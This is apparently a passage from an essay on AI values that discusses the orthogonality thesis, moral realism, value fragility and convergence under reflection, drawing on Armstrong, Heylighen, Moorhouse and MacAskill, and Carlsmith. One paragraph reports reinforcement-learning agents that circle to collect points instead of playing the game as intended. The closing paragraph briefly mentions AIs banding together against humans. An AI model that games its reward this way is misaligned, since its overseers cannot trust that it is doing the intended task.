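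Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately predicts the consequences of any decision. Suppose somebody connects it to a less capable AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The second AI queries the oracle about each of its options and chooses the one that yields the most paperclips. Together, the two systems form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Armstrong thinks that anyone who rejects orthogonality would have to hold that nobody could build such an oracle. He adds that designers with immoral goals would try to stop their machines from becoming moral, so any convergence on morality would have to happen despite their best efforts.

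*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues against a needlessly strong claim, that every superintelligence people could design would have one of a small set of goals. His opponents can instead claim only that moral goals are likely. The oracle argument suggests that an immoral superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

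A chain of tendencies can be much weaker than any one of them. If realism had a 65% chance of being true, discovery a 70% chance given realism, and sufficient motivation a 50% chance given discovery, the route would have only a 23% chance of working. These figures are invented, but a commenter on the six-step argument similarly argued that its steps describe tendencies that may be weak and that other factors may oppose. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* also defends the idea that a superintelligence would recognise what is worth pursuing, yet puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis near 50%. Even someone persuaded by the argument has little reason to rely on it for safety.

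Existing AI also provides some evidence for orthogonality. Dung notes that developers can use reinforcement learning to train systems to maximise almost any reward, including a simple game score. Some of these systems have gone round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. We don't yet know whether developers could train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities with any reward they liked.

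Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that orthogonality fails for language models even if there are no moral truths. These models learn human values from text along with human knowledge, and the values help them focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without such values would face the frame problem, in which possibilities multiply so quickly that no physical computer could evaluate them all.

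But a paperclip maximiser could use rough rules of thumb, just as a chess program plays well without examining every possible game. A model that behaves well because it has absorbed human values relies on a learned description of them, so specification fragility applies to it too. Heylighen accepts that the real challenge is to make sure models apply these values intelligently.

### An alien truth or scattered ideals

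Perhaps people could take the same route with the help of AI advisers. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. A surprising number of readers of early drafts thought they would, and expected that even a global dictator would have a good chance of doing the same.

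Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful, partly because few people now seem to want to do whatever is best because it is best. Someone devoted to helping the poor may not want to switch to something else that would do more good. Present agreement about health and wealth is also not strong evidence that people would agree after long reflection, since both are useful for almost any purpose.

They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place and walk in directions one degree apart are about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Reflection could instead bring people's values closer together, but the similarity of those values today doesn't show that it would.

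Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if robust realism is true, because there would then be a correct view for people to find. But moral facts that don't depend on human attitudes may be far from what anyone wants, and the correct view would probably seem weird or even alien to most people.

If internalism is also true, people may avoid learning facts that would motivate them to act against their own interests, just as they avoid lectures about donating to charity. If internalism is false, they may learn the facts without changing their behavior. Greater wealth might not help much either. Forethought roughly estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what a 5% return on their wealth would earn.

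It is uncertain how far the moral truth would differ from human morality. Realists who think evolution left human morality roughly right can expect a smaller gap, but on a fussy view even a small gap could lose a lot of value.

Subjectivism brings morality closer to what people want, but makes it less likely that they will all want the same thing. On the simple version, accurate convergence would mean that society came to share the speaker's present preferences. On the idealised version, everyone would have to reach nearly the same values after reflection. This would be easier if there were one objectively correct way to reflect, but that idea is hard to reconcile with the doubts about objective correctness that lead people to subjectivism. Without such a standard, people must decide for themselves how much to trust their first intuitions, how much simplicity should count, and how far arguments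 should move them from their original views.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call such choices "free parameters" and think there are too many for people to settle them all the same way. Even two classical utilitarians could settle on different kinds of pleasure. If they faced 20 independent choices and had a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time.

That calculation probably understates agreement, since people with similar brains and upbringings may make many of the choices the same way. Disagreement also matters less on easygoing views, because people who choose differently can still be happy with one another's futures. The argument therefore depends on both anti-realism and the earlier case for fussy views.

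Groups with different ideals could trade, so Moorhouse and MacAskill don't conclude that a great future is very unlikely. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Considerations like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

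### Fragility between people

Carlsmith asks whether fragility should also make people wary of one another. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI reflecting on its values could go in countless directions, guided by little except consistency and its starting point. Humans also have conflicting impulses and different starting points. If value is fragile and no moral truth guides their reflection, people may be paperclip maximizers relative to one another. Realism would help only to the extent that people could discover the moral truth and care about it.

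He borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, in the San Francisco Bay Area, all the train lines follow the same route, so passengers can take any of them. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Ethical theories similarly agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. But classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss if they could rearrange it, while negative utilitarians, who want above all to prevent suffering, might prefer it empty.

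Selfishness can divide people even if they agree completely on what makes a life go well, because each wants a good life for themselves.

Taken to the extreme, this reasoning would lead each person to trust only their present self with the future, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks many of its assumptions are questionable. But he regards the idea that most people would converge after reflection as a strong empirical hypothesis that needs a defence.

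He also thinks much of the problem comes from imagining an agent that becomes a dictator and optimises the whole universe for its own values. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep anyone from gaining absolute power.

A commenter on his essay doubted that adding powerful beings with different values always makes things worse for those already here. If it did, ordinary population growth would be bad for existing people too, but the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter acknowledged that the comparison is less reassuring if the newcomers are AIs that are warlike or band together against humans.
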